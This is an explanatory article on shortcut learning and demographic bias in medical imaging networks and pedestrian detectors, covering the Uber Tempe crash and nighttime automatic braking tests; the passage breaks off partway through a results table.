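The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on the mixed test set, but none of this improvement carried over to Indiana. The shortcut may also have made the network worse in Indiana, where its AUC fell from 0.732 to 0.641, but this is less certain. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so each AUC has a margin of error of roughly 0.09 either way, and the fall could be due to chance.

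One of the strongest clues to the hospital was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because when Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

Training at a single hospital doesn't rule out shortcuts either. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays of inpatients from those of emergency patients without error, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1%, compared with 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only after looking through the images by hand. G-AUDIT, a method for auditing datasets, partly automates that search.

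If hospitals serve different racial or income groups, and a network gives lower pneumonia scores to every patient from a hospital with little recorded pneumonia, its error rates can also differ between those groups.

### COVID-19 models trained on two separate collections

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers took all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021). They combined 408 COVID-19 images, largely from figures in scientific papers, with the much larger ChestX-ray14 dataset, whose images all predate the pandemic.

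The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did poorly on the first collection. The Spanish positive and negative images came from the same region, but from different sets of hospitals and different years.

DeGrave and colleagues checked whether something other than shortcuts could explain the drop. Simpler networks did no better. Counting an image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it didn't help either, which ruled out the explanation that many of the Spanish patients had tested positive but had normal-looking lungs.

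They then used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the score. The maps highlighted the lungs in some images, but also side markers, arrows and the edges of the picture. To confirm that the markers affected the score, the team swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell to about 1/280 of their earlier value for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. This test used one pair of images, so it shows that a marker can affect the score, but not how often markers determine the result.

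Testing a network on images from another hospital can fail to reveal a shortcut that also works there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back, in images from new hospitals. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both hospitals, a network could use sex as a shortcut and still pass the test. The researchers conclude that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance.

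Better data collection can remove some of these shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* trained networks to recognise only differences in sharpness or contrast, then tested whether the networks could separate positive from negative COVID-19 images. They could in COVIDx, which computer scientists assembled, but not in three collections that medical professionals curated. Those three may still contain other shortcuts.

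### Staining and ancestry in tissue slides

Microscope slides also carry marks of the hospital that made them. Laboratories dye thin slices of tissue to make the cells visible, and the colours vary with the dyes, the thickness of the slice and the scanner. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy and bias*, studied slides from over 3,000 patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection from many hospitals. Networks could identify the hospital even after standard colour correction. The hospitals' patients differed in ancestry, so these marks also gave some information about a patient's ethnicity.

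Suppose one hospital supplies most of the slides from patients of African ancestry, and its patients have longer recorded survival than those at other hospitals. A network trained to predict survival could learn to associate the shade of purple in that hospital's slides with long survival. At a new hospital whose slides are a similar purple, it would overestimate survival for patients of every ancestry. At the original hospital, its predictions for patients of African ancestry would look accurate, even if it had learned little about their tumours. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises developers to test such systems separately by ethnicity and by scanning equipment, which requires datasets to record both.

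### Recognising race from an image

In these tissue slides, the hospital was a clue to ancestry. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) found in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that networks can recognise race in X-rays and scans with no such apparent clue, a task radiologists generally believe is impossible. The study used patients' self-reported race, which it treats as a social category rather than a biological one. The table gives the AUC for recognising Black patients.

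| Type of image | Patients | AUC, same dataset | AUC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 208,991 in three datasets | 0.94–0.99 | 0.96–0.98 |
| Chest CT | 512 | 0.96 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Neck X-ray | 997 | 0.92 | not tested |
| Hand X-ray | 691 | 0.87 or 0.91 | not tested |
| Mammogram | 27,160 | 0.81 | not tested |

The paper gives two figures for hand X-rays. The chest X-ray results are the best supported, because the networks worked almost as well on datasets from other hospitals.

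Gichoya and colleagues tried to find out how the networks identified race. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and breast density and age together reached 0.61. Disease labels reached at most 0.61, and a model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. The networks still predicted race with an AUC of 0.94 among patients with no finding, and 0.94–0.96 after the team removed the brightest parts of the image, where bone shows up, though this may have left some bone visible.

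Differences in disease could contribute more than these figures, based on the labels alone, suggest. When the team trained a network on a set with an equal distribution of diseases, its AUC fell to 0.75. That is still well above guessing, and the set may have been smaller, which could explain part of the drop.

The networks didn't depend on any single part of the image to recognise race. In most cases, a ninth of a chest X-ray was enough for almost the same accuracy as the whole image. Networks also recognised race in images filtered so heavily that radiologists couldn't tell they were X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues conclude that developers probably can't make a network "colourblind" by removing the relevant features. Their results cover only Asian, Black and White patients, because datasets recorded Hispanic ethnicity inconsistently and had too few patients from other groups.

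X-ray machine settings explain part of the result. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that the way hospitals take and process images influences a network's predictions of race. Settings can act as a clue if, for instance, a hospital uses portable scanners more often for one group than for another. Lotter also found that correcting for such differences, without using anyone's race, reduced the underdiagnosis gap that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported. This fits Alloula and colleagues' finding that rebalancing chest X-rays by view or scanner type mattered more than rebalancing by race. But Gichoya and colleagues' networks still recognised race when all the images came from one type of equipment, so settings can't be the whole explanation.

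### Testing whether disease predictions use race

A network can contain information about race without using it to diagnose disease. Researchers often test for such information by taking a network trained to detect disease, replacing its last layer, and training only that layer to predict race. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* used this method on networks for chest X-rays, eye images and skin images, and found information about age, sex and race in all three.

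Glocker and colleagues showed that a network doesn't necessarily use race just because this test detects it. The new layer recognised race with an AUC of 0.78 to 0.80 when added to a disease network trained on CheXpert, 0.77 to 0.79 with a network trained only on everyday photographs, and 0.67 to 0.75 with a network whose parameters were random. A network's internal values can therefore help predict race simply because they describe the image in detail. The test is informative only when the new layer can't recognise race, since a network can't use information that it doesn't contain.

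To look for signs that the disease network used race, the researchers then trained one network to predict disease, race and sex together. It detected disease about as well as a network trained on disease alone. Its AUC for race was about 0.17 higher than that of the frozen disease network, so the disease network had encoded race much less strongly than it could have.

Glocker and colleagues also applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a network's internal values vary most. In the ordinary disease network, the main direction separated patients with fluid around the lungs from those with no finding. Patients' positions along this direction did not differ visibly by race or sex, although one of the four statistical comparisons, between Asian and Black patients, was significant. They found no strong evidence that the network used race, but warned that their methods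 could miss a weak effect.

One gap in CheXpert remained unexplained after the team resampled the test images to equalise age and disease rates. The network detected fluid around the lungs in 72% of the Black patients' X-rays that showed it and 78% of the White patients', compared with 71% and 77% before resampling. AUC was also slightly lower for Black patients (0.85, compared with 0.87), so a different threshold would not fully close the gap. Label errors, which resampling can't correct, could be a cause.

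In another test, Glocker and colleagues ran each network on the other hospital's data. The network trained on CheXpert wrongly labelled 25% of sick Black patients and 19% of sick White patients in MIMIC as "no finding", the same rates as the network trained on MIMIC. They take this as a sign that the gap comes from the make-up of the test set rather than from a bias learned in training. But the two training sets contain a similar bias. The odds of "no finding" are about 1.3 times as high for Black patients as for White patients in CheXpert, and 1.5 times as high in MIMIC. Both networks could have learned to raise the "no finding" score for Black patients, and this test would not reveal it.

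A more direct approach is to change how strongly a network encodes a trait and see whether its errors change too. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* measures the correlation between encoding strength and errors across versions of a network, first for chest X-rays and then for skin disease. If the error gap between groups widens as the encoding gets stronger, the network is probably using the trait, or something closely tied to it, as a shortcut. If the gap stays the same, something else is more likely to be causing it.

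### Foundation models

Many developers now start from a foundation model rather than training a whole network. Glocker, Jones and colleagues examined one such model in a second study, *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023). Google researchers had trained it on more than 800,000 chest X-rays, over 700,000 of them from India. The study used 127,118 CheXpert images from 42,884 patients and compared the model with an ordinary DenseNet-121 trained on the same images.

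They repeated their analysis of the main directions of variation, focusing on the three most closely related to disease. The foundation model's internal values differed significantly between racial groups or sexes in 10 of 12 comparisons, while the ordinary network's differed in 4.

The foundation model also had larger performance gaps, even after resampling to equalise age and disease rates. Glocker and colleagues measured performance with Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Compared with the average over all groups, J was 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women on "no finding" and 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients on fluid around the lungs. These are relative changes, so if the average J were 0.50, an 11% drop would bring it to 0.445. At the same false alarm rate, the model would then miss 5.5 more of every 100 sick patients.

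Part of the difference may come from limited access to Google's model. Google provided the model's internal values through an online service but not its parameters, so Glocker and colleagues could train only new layers on top of it. In the DenseNet-121, every layer had adapted to CheXpert. They also knew too little about the training data for Google's model to trace the bias to its source.

More recent models also encode patient traits. Yang and colleagues tested CheXzero on 480 MIMIC X-rays, balanced by sex, age group and race. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal values predicted these traits better than three chest radiologists, each with over ten years' experience. However, the radiologists had no practice at the task, while the classifier learned from labelled examples. This is another version of the frozen-network test, so it can't show that CheXzero's larger gaps in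 miss rates come from using race or sex.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, use MIMIC images to examine whether disease predictions depend on patient traits. One of their methods, residualization, subtracts from a model's internal values the part that a trait such as sex can predict. If the disease predictions change afterwards, they depended on that part. A linear version can miss cases where the model combines the trait with other features in nonlinear ways.

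Vision-language models that answer questions about an image may have similar problems. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested general-purpose models and medical ones such as MedGemma, and found that good average accuracy could hide a sharp drop in performance on particular findings. It gave every demographic group the same mix of findings and labels, so differing disease rates could not create a gap between groups. It also repeated its main test on a dataset where a radiologist had outlined each pneumothorax, because some labels in ChestX-ray14 apply to images taken after treatment. An outline confirms that the collapsed lung is visible, but the image may still contain a drain. Researchers would have to score images with and without drains separately, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did in 2019, to find out whether these models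 miss untreated patients.

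## Why pedestrian detectors miss some people more than others

Wrong labels are less of a problem in street images than in chest X-rays, because anyone can usually see whether a person is in the picture. It is harder to explain why detectors miss some of these people. Children, for example, are both rare in driving datasets and smaller than adults, and either fact could make a detector miss them more often.

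### The first tests, in 2019

*Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) compared how well detectors find people with lighter skin (Fitzpatrick types I to III) and darker skin (types IV to VI). The researchers used BDD100K, a collection of driving images from New York and the San Francisco area. Even the same annotator sometimes labelled a small picture differently the second time, so they kept only people whose bounding boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels. Three paid online workers labelled each person in the training images, and at least two had to agree, which left 2,724 light-skinned and 789 dark-skinned people. The researchers labelled another 387 light-skinned and 100 dark-skinned people themselves and used these for their main tests.

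Average precision is high when a detector finds most people and draws few false boxes. Across eight ready-made detectors, it averaged 92.0% for light-skinned people and 91.4% for dark-skinned people when a predicted box had to overlap the real one by 50%, the usual threshold. When the required overlap was 75%, the averages fell to 67.1% and 55.9%. The detectors therefore found both groups about equally well, but drew less accurate boxes around people with darker skin.

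Differences between the datasets' bounding boxes might explain part of that gap. The eight detectors were trained on MS COCO, a general collection of photographs. Its boxes around people generally leave out umbrellas and suitcases, which BDD100K's boxes often include. When Wilson and colleagues trained one of the designs on BDD100K instead, the gap at 75% overlap was 6.3 points, compared with 9.5 for the COCO version.

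The test was also small. Wilson and colleagues estimate that a score based on 100 dark-skinned people could be wrong by 17 points, and that confirming a 5-point gap would take about 4,000 dark-skinned and 12,000 light-skinned people. However, they found a gap in the same direction for every model, and again when they tested on the larger training set.

In the same year, Brandao examined age and sex in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*. He took published results for 33 detection methods on the INRIA Person Dataset, a set of photographs from streets and other urban places, and added the age and sex of each person. Of the 33 methods, 27 missed children more often than adults, including the 24 most accurate. Those 24 missed children 1.4 times as often as adults on average, a gap of 7 percentage points. The average gap between women and men was 1 point and not statistically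 significant.

The methods agree, but the test set has only about 41 children, so a gap of 7 points corresponds to about three of them. Brandao's significance test compares methods, and all the methods ran on the same images, so three children in awkward positions could make every method look biased. Most of the methods also predate modern neural networks.

### Eight detectors and 591 children

Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger test of modern networks in *Unveiling the Blind Spots*, a revised preprint of a study later published in a journal as *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2025). They tested eight published detectors on 8,311 images from four test sets. Four of the detectors recognise many kinds of object, and the other four (ALFNet, CSP, MGAN and PRNet) are designed for pedestrians. Two annotators judged each person's age and sex by appearance, and a third settled disagreements.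 The 3,513 skin-tone labels came from Wilson and colleagues.

Children made up 4.9% of the labelled people in CityPersons, 2.9% in BDD100K, 2.2% in EuroCity's daytime images and 1.6% in its night images. Brandao compares these shares with the 18% of France's population that is under 15, but notes that children are often in school when photographers are out.

| Detector | All images: adults missed, children missed | Night images: adults missed, children missed |
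|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 12.6%, 42.5% | 17.8%, 54.9% |
| RetinaNet | 14.4%, 44.3% | 19.0%, 62.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2%, 26.1% | 7.3%, 33.8% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1%, 26.6% | 6.8%, 33.8% |
| ALFNet | 36.6%, 53.5% | 65.1%, 83.1% |
| CSP | 37.7%, 50.4% | 63.4%, 76.1% |
| MGAN | 33.6%, 46.5% | 49.7%, 69.0% |
| PRNet | 44.7%, 61.3% | 72.6%, 93.0% |
| Average | 23.8%, 43.9% | 37.7%, 63.2% |

Every detector missed children significantly more often than adults. The difference was also significant in 30 of the 32 detector-dataset pairs, so this finding is much firmer than Brandao's.

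The gap between miss rates for children and adults is a poor guide to which detector is safest for children. CSP has the smallest gap, at 13 percentage points, but it misses half of all children. Faster R-CNN has a 21-point gap and misses children five times as often as adults, yet it misses only about half as many children as CSP.

### The skin-tone result that changed

The first version of this study, an August 2023 preprint, became known for a different finding. It reported that the detectors missed dark-skinned pedestrians more often than light-skinned ones, by an average of 7.52 percentage points (IoT World Today, *Self-Driving Cars May Be Biased Against Skin Color, Children*). Nearly all of this gap came from two detectors. *Seeing Darker-Skinned Pedestrians*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists gaps of 30.71 points for YOLOX and 28.03 for RetinaNet, which alone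 would add 7.34 points to an average over eight detectors.

In the revision, the average difference is 0.44 points in the other direction, with miss rates of 30.15% for light-skinned people and 29.71% for dark-skinned people. Both versions report miss rates in dry weather, so readers can compare them detector by detector.

| Detector | Light skin: first version, revision | Dark skin: first version, revision |
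|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 6.5%, 4.2% | 33.7%, 3.5% |
| RetinaNet | 8.8%, 6.6% | 33.2%, 3.8% |
| Faster R-CNN | 4.7%, 4.6% | 3.0%, 2.6% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.0%, 3.9% | 2.8%, 2.6% |
| ALFNet | 34.7%, 34.9% | 37.0%, 36.9% |
| CSP | 52.9%, 53.1% | 57.1%, 57.0% |
| MGAN | 44.5%, 44.7% | 47.9%, 47.8% |
| PRNet | 51.6%, 52.0% | 53.0%, 52.9% |

Li and colleagues do not explain the change, and their revised introduction still describes significant bias by skin tone. They may have switched to stronger versions of YOLOX and RetinaNet, since both also missed far fewer adults in the revision (10% instead of 28% for YOLOX in dry weather). But a stronger detector should help both groups similarly, and YOLOX's miss rate fell by nine tenths for dark-skinned people and only about a third for light-skinned people, so a mistake in the first analysis is at least as likely.

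The old result about skin tone is still in circulation. *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023), a press release from King's College London, one of the universities involved, gives a gap of just over 7.5%. Government Technology's *Are driverless cars less effective at spotting kids and people of color?* answers "It appears so." The OECD's AI incident database lists the research as *Study Finds AI Bias in Autonomous Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Systems* (2023). *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), a research paper on detection in bad weather, repeats the claim.

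The press release added that the disadvantage for dark-skinned people grew in poor light. In the revision, the detectors missed light-skinned people more often than dark-skinned people at night, by 3.2 points. Wilson and colleagues had also found that dark-skinned people were detected better at night, though their night images included only 15 dark-skinned people. Khoshkdahan and colleagues nevertheless cite that study as evidence that detectors miss darker-skinned people more often in low light.

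The average difference in the revision is small because opposite results partly cancel out. The four general detectors missed light-skinned people more often, by 1.4 to 3.9 percentage points, while three of the four pedestrian detectors missed dark-skinned people more often, by 1.4 to 3.4 points. Only three of the differences were statistically significant, and in all three the detector missed light-skinned people more often.

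With the standard overlap rule, the 2019 study and the revision both find little or no disadvantage for darker skin, but they cover only people who appear large in the image. *An Integrated Roadside Sensing and Communication Framework for Vulnerable Road User Safety* (2026) found that 83% of the pedestrians detected in roadside camera images had boxes smaller than 2,000 pixels, a fifth of Wilson and colleagues' minimum. Cameras on cars have a different view, but they also capture many people at a distance, and whether skin tone affects the detection of those people is unknown.

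### Too small or too rare

A person's height in an image depends on distance:

height in pixels = focal length in pixels × real height / distance.

In an image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 1.7-metre adult 30 metres away appears 57 pixels tall. A 1.1-metre child at the same distance appears 37 pixels tall, and the child's bounding box has about 42% of the area of the adult's. The child would have to be 19 metres away to appear as tall as the adult.

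Li and colleagues attribute the age gap to size, because children and missed pedestrians both tended to have small bounding boxes. Size alone could produce a gap as large as the one they found. Suppose a detector misses 50% of people with small boxes and 10% of people with large ones, whatever their age. If 80% of children but only 30% of adults have small boxes, the detector misses 42% of children and 22% of adults.

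That example doesn't show that size is the cause. A direct test would compare children and adults whose bounding boxes are the same height, which neither Li and colleagues nor Brandao did. Brandao came closer by testing only people near the camera, and the gap between children and adults remained. But nearby people still vary in size, and the test included very few children.

Even if the gap disappeared at equal box height, a car would still miss more children than adults at any given distance. The comparison would help in choosing a remedy, since a sharper camera helps with small figures, while more pictures of children help with unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues' 20-point gap may even understate the difference at equal distance, because the children in their test were probably closer to the camera than the adults. In the example above, their 50-pixel minimum height would include adults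 up to 34 metres away but children only up to 22 metres.

*Age Should Not Matter* (2022) describes experiments on both explanations using SSD, an older detector that shrinks every image to a fixed size before processing it. If SSD shrinks a photograph from 1,200 pixels wide to 300, a child 24 pixels wide becomes only 6 pixels wide. The researchers tried inputs of 150, 300 and 600 pixels, and larger inputs substantially lowered miss rates. The miss rate for children was especially high with the smallest input. Because this experiment varied the resolution directly, it is better evidence for the effect of size than a comparison of box sizes.

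To test whether the rarity of children in the training set matters, the researchers added mirror images of the children already in it. In two of three training settings, the miss rate fell for adults and did not change for children. They conclude that the number of children in the training data is not a cause of the gap. This goes too far, because a mirror image shows the same child in the same clothes and nearly the same posture, so the number of different children stayed the same.

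Another of their experiments suggests that more varied data can help. They used a detector to label people in a large collection of photographs of places, then added these photographs to the first stage of training. The miss rate fell by up to 3.9 points for children and 0.4 for adults. They report the disparity between children and adults as a standard deviation, which for two groups is half the gap. Doubling their figures gives gaps of 6.2 to 9.2 points before the change and 4.2 to 5.8 after.

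An earlier paper from the same team, *Robust Self-Trained Person Detection for Vulnerable Road Users* (Kogure, Watabe and colleagues, 2021), found no such advantage for children. It used the same approach to collect 9.7 million boxes, and miss rates fell by up to 9.2 points for adults, 8.5 for children and 6.5 for elderly people. In both papers the extra images showed people of all ages, so neither isolates the effect of adding children.

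Brandao's results also varied with the training data. The 21 methods trained on INRIA images alone had an average age gap of 4 points, and six trained on both INRIA and another dataset, Caltech, had a gap of 10. Two methods trained on INRIA plus extra images did 8 points better on children than on adults. The methods also differed in design, and the last group had only two, so this is only weak evidence that training data affects the age gap.

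King's College London also attributes the skin-tone gap largely to rarity, because training collections contain more light-skinned than dark-skinned people, but the revised results leave almost no gap to explain. Wilson and colleagues tested part of this explanation on the gap they found at 75% overlap. Light-skinned people outnumbered dark-skinned people by about 3.5 to 1 in their training data, so they retrained the detector with extra weight on its errors for dark-skinned people. Tripling the weight raised scores for both groups and narrowed the gap from 6.3 to 5.1 points, while a tenfold weight narrowed it only to 5.8. The low weight of dark-skinned people in the average loss therefore explains little of the gap, though reweighting can't make up for a lack of variety in the images.

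For children, the missing experiment is to train the same detector twice, once with many new examples of children and once with the same number of new examples of adults, and compare the results at each box height. Suitable images are becoming easier to find. *Comparison of Deep Object Detectors on a New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset* (Sharma, Hade and Tian) introduces a collection of public images with children labeled as a separate class.

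### Darkness

Li and colleagues' detectors missed 19% of adults and 41% of children by day, and 38% of adults and 63% of children at night. The gap between children and adults grew from 22.5 to 25.5 points, which the researchers interpret as a sign that darkness worsens the bias against children. But judging from the published percentages, only 71 of the 591 children appeared in night images, so the margin of error on that 3-point increase is roughly 12 points either way. The relative disparity shrank, with children's miss rate falling from 2.2 times that of adults by day to 1.7 times at night.

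The evidence for a gap between women and men at night is stronger, because each group has many more people. By day, the detectors missed 17.3% of women and 17.2% of men. At night, they missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men, and the difference was significant for six of the eight detectors. In EuroCity's night images alone, all eight missed a larger share of women than men, so the gap doesn't come from mixing datasets. Its cause is unknown. Women's shorter average height doesn't by itself explain why the gap appears only at night. Women's clothing may stand out less against a dark street, and the gap did widen in low-contrast images.

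Darkness affected some detectors far more than others. Cascade R-CNN missed 4.5% of adults by day and 6.8% at night, while ALFNet's miss rate rose from 27% to 65%. Training data may well explain the difference. CityPersons contains only daytime images, and the versions of ALFNet, CSP and MGAN that Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested had been trained on it. If Li and colleagues used the same versions, those networks were trained without any nighttime images.

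Rain raised the average miss rate for adults from 18% to 29%. Judging by the percentages, only 20 children appeared in rainy images, too few to measure any change in the gap between children's and adults' miss rates.

### Posture and hidden legs

Size and light do not account for every missed pedestrian. Khoshkdahan and colleagues studied posture using images from 31 European cities. Annotators had marked 17 points on each person's body, such as the knees and wrists, and noted which were hidden. A program classified each person's posture from the angles between these points. For example, it counted legs as together if neither knee was bent by more than 12 degrees and the legs either were nearly parallel or did not spread apart from the hips.

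The table gives the average difference in miss rate across their eight detectors, with a confidence threshold of 0.25.

| People missed more often | Compared with | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Legs together | Legs apart or knee bent | 6.8 |
| Both arms fairly straight | At least one elbow bent | 4.9 |
| Seen from the side | Seen from the front | 3.0 |
| Seen from the side | Seen from behind | 6.3 |
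| Hip, knee or ankle hidden | Same joint visible | 21.1 |
| Shoulder, elbow or wrist hidden | Same joint visible | 12.2 |
| Eye, ear or nose hidden | Same feature visible | 4.7 |

A side view is especially dangerous to miss, because it often shows someone crossing the road.

The posture gaps hardly changed when the team kept only people more than 110 pixels tall, so distance doesn't explain them. Width might explain them. People with their legs together and arms straight form a narrower shape, which gives the detector fewer pixels to work with and less room for sideways error.

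Rarity doesn't explain these gaps well. Three quarters of the people had straight arms, yet the detectors missed them more often than people with bent arms. Side and back views were about equally common, at 31% and 30%, so rarity would not explain a difference between them. These shares describe the test images, though, and the training images may have had a different mix.

The study did not compare age groups, but it casts some doubt on Brandao's suggestion that detectors might miss children more often because they run, play and bend down more than adults. People in these images were easier to detect when their legs were apart and their knees and elbows were bent, as in running. Crouching may have a different effect, since it also makes a small figure shorter.

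Detectors are more likely to miss children than adults when an object hides the legs, because it covers a larger share of a child's body. A car bonnet 0.9 metres high leaves the top 47% of a 1.7-metre adult visible behind it, but only the top 18% of a 1.1-metre child. Li and colleagues labelled only people who were mostly in plain view, so the 20-point gap they found between children and adults leaves out most such cases.

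Khoshkdahan and colleagues also tested YOLOv12, a general detector released in 2025. At a threshold of 0.25, its larger version missed 19% of pedestrians, and its gap between people with legs together and legs apart was 12.1 points, well above the average for the eight detectors. Extra training on CityPersons reduced the smaller version's leg gap from 12.6 to 6.8 points at a threshold of 0.75, but increased its gap between side and back views from 7.7 to 11.5 points.

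In one study, Cascade R-CNN had the lowest miss rate and the smallest differences in miss rate between postures, and more accurate detectors generally had smaller differences. Li and colleagues found a different pattern for age. Their two most accurate detectors, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, missed the fewest children but had larger gaps between children and adults than any of the four pedestrian detectors they tested.

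## From a missed detection to a collision

Researchers measure detectors' miss rates for children and adults on single photographs, but a self-driving car takes many images every second and combines them with data from other sensors. A tracker links detections of the same object over time and calculates its speed and direction. Other software predicts where the object will go, and slows or steers the car if the object's path would cross the car's. A miss in one image therefore rarely causes a crash, but a car can hit a pedestrian whom its sensors have detected for several seconds.

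### Repeated images and lost time

Suppose a detector misses 40% of children in single photographs, and a car's camera takes ten images a second. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing a child in all ten images is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000. But if the detector misses the same 40% of children in every image, perhaps because they wear dark coats or stand partly behind a parked car, four in ten children remain undetected for the whole second. A test on separate photographs would give a 40% miss rate in both cases.

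Even if the misses are independent, they can delay braking. Trackers often wait for several detections in a row before treating an object as real, because a single box may be a false alarm. With a miss rate of *m*, the average number of images needed to get three detections in a row is

(1/(1 − *m*)³ − 1)/*m*.

The eight detectors that Li and colleagues tested missed an average of 23.8% of adults and 43.9% of children. At those rates, the tracker needs on average 5.3 images to confirm an adult and 10.6 to confirm a child. At ten images a second, it confirms the child about half a second later than the adult.

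A car travelling at 40 km/h covers 5.6 metres in half a second. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead, and the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared as soon as the tracker confirms them. The car stops just short of the adult but hits the child at about 32 km/h. The real difference at 15 metres is probably smaller, because nearby children appear larger and are easier to detect. If the pedestrian is in plain view from 60 metres away, the car can stop in time for either the adult or the child.

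Many self-driving cars also carry radar, which measures distance with radio waves, and lidar, which uses laser pulses. Both work in the dark. If a camera misses 40% of children, a lidar misses 5%, and the misses are unrelated, both sensors will miss only 2% of children. In practice the misses are probably related, because a small child fills fewer pixels and also reflects fewer laser pulses.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

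On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software, a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. Radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres ahead. The software tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian.

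| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
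| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane, and treated an "other" object as stationary. Whenever the classification changed, it discarded the earlier positions. The woman was walking across the road, but the software repeatedly treated her as a new object that was standing still or moving along the next lane. It identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

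Classifying her as a pedestrian might not have been enough, because the software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could use their measured speed to predict that they would cross, but only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. A design like this could put some groups at greater risk even if the detector were equally accurate for everyone, for example if people in areas with few crosswalks cross between them more often.

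The software also delayed braking. When a hazard required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, the software waited one second so that it could check the hazard was real or the operator could take over. Uber had added this pause because false alarms could make the car brake violently. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. In Tempe, hard braking could not prevent the collision, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

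The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h). Braking at 7 metres per second squared from the moment the software identified the emergency would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 17 mph. But the software limited how quickly braking could build up, so reaching full force would have taken 1.4 seconds.

Volvo's own emergency braking was off because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes had no rule for which system's commands to follow. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's walk across the road with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, though Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

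The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She was streaming a video on her phone, and an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed and to allow for people crossing anywhere. It also removed the one-second pause and let the car brake hard even if that would only soften an impact. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and stopped the car in time.

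### Automatic braking and reflective clothing

Many ordinary cars have automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes if the driver doesn't react to a hazard. Testers can check the whole process from detection to braking by driving such a car at a dummy. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, has found that these systems reduce pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but have a negligible effect on dark roads (*High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*, 2025).

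To test whether brighter clothing or better street lighting would help, Kidd and Spivey (2024) drove three 2023 cars at 25 mph (40 km/h) towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the road (*A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*). The table gives the average speed reduction for two of the cars with low-beam headlights.

| Car and street lighting | Black clothing | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White clothing |
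|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

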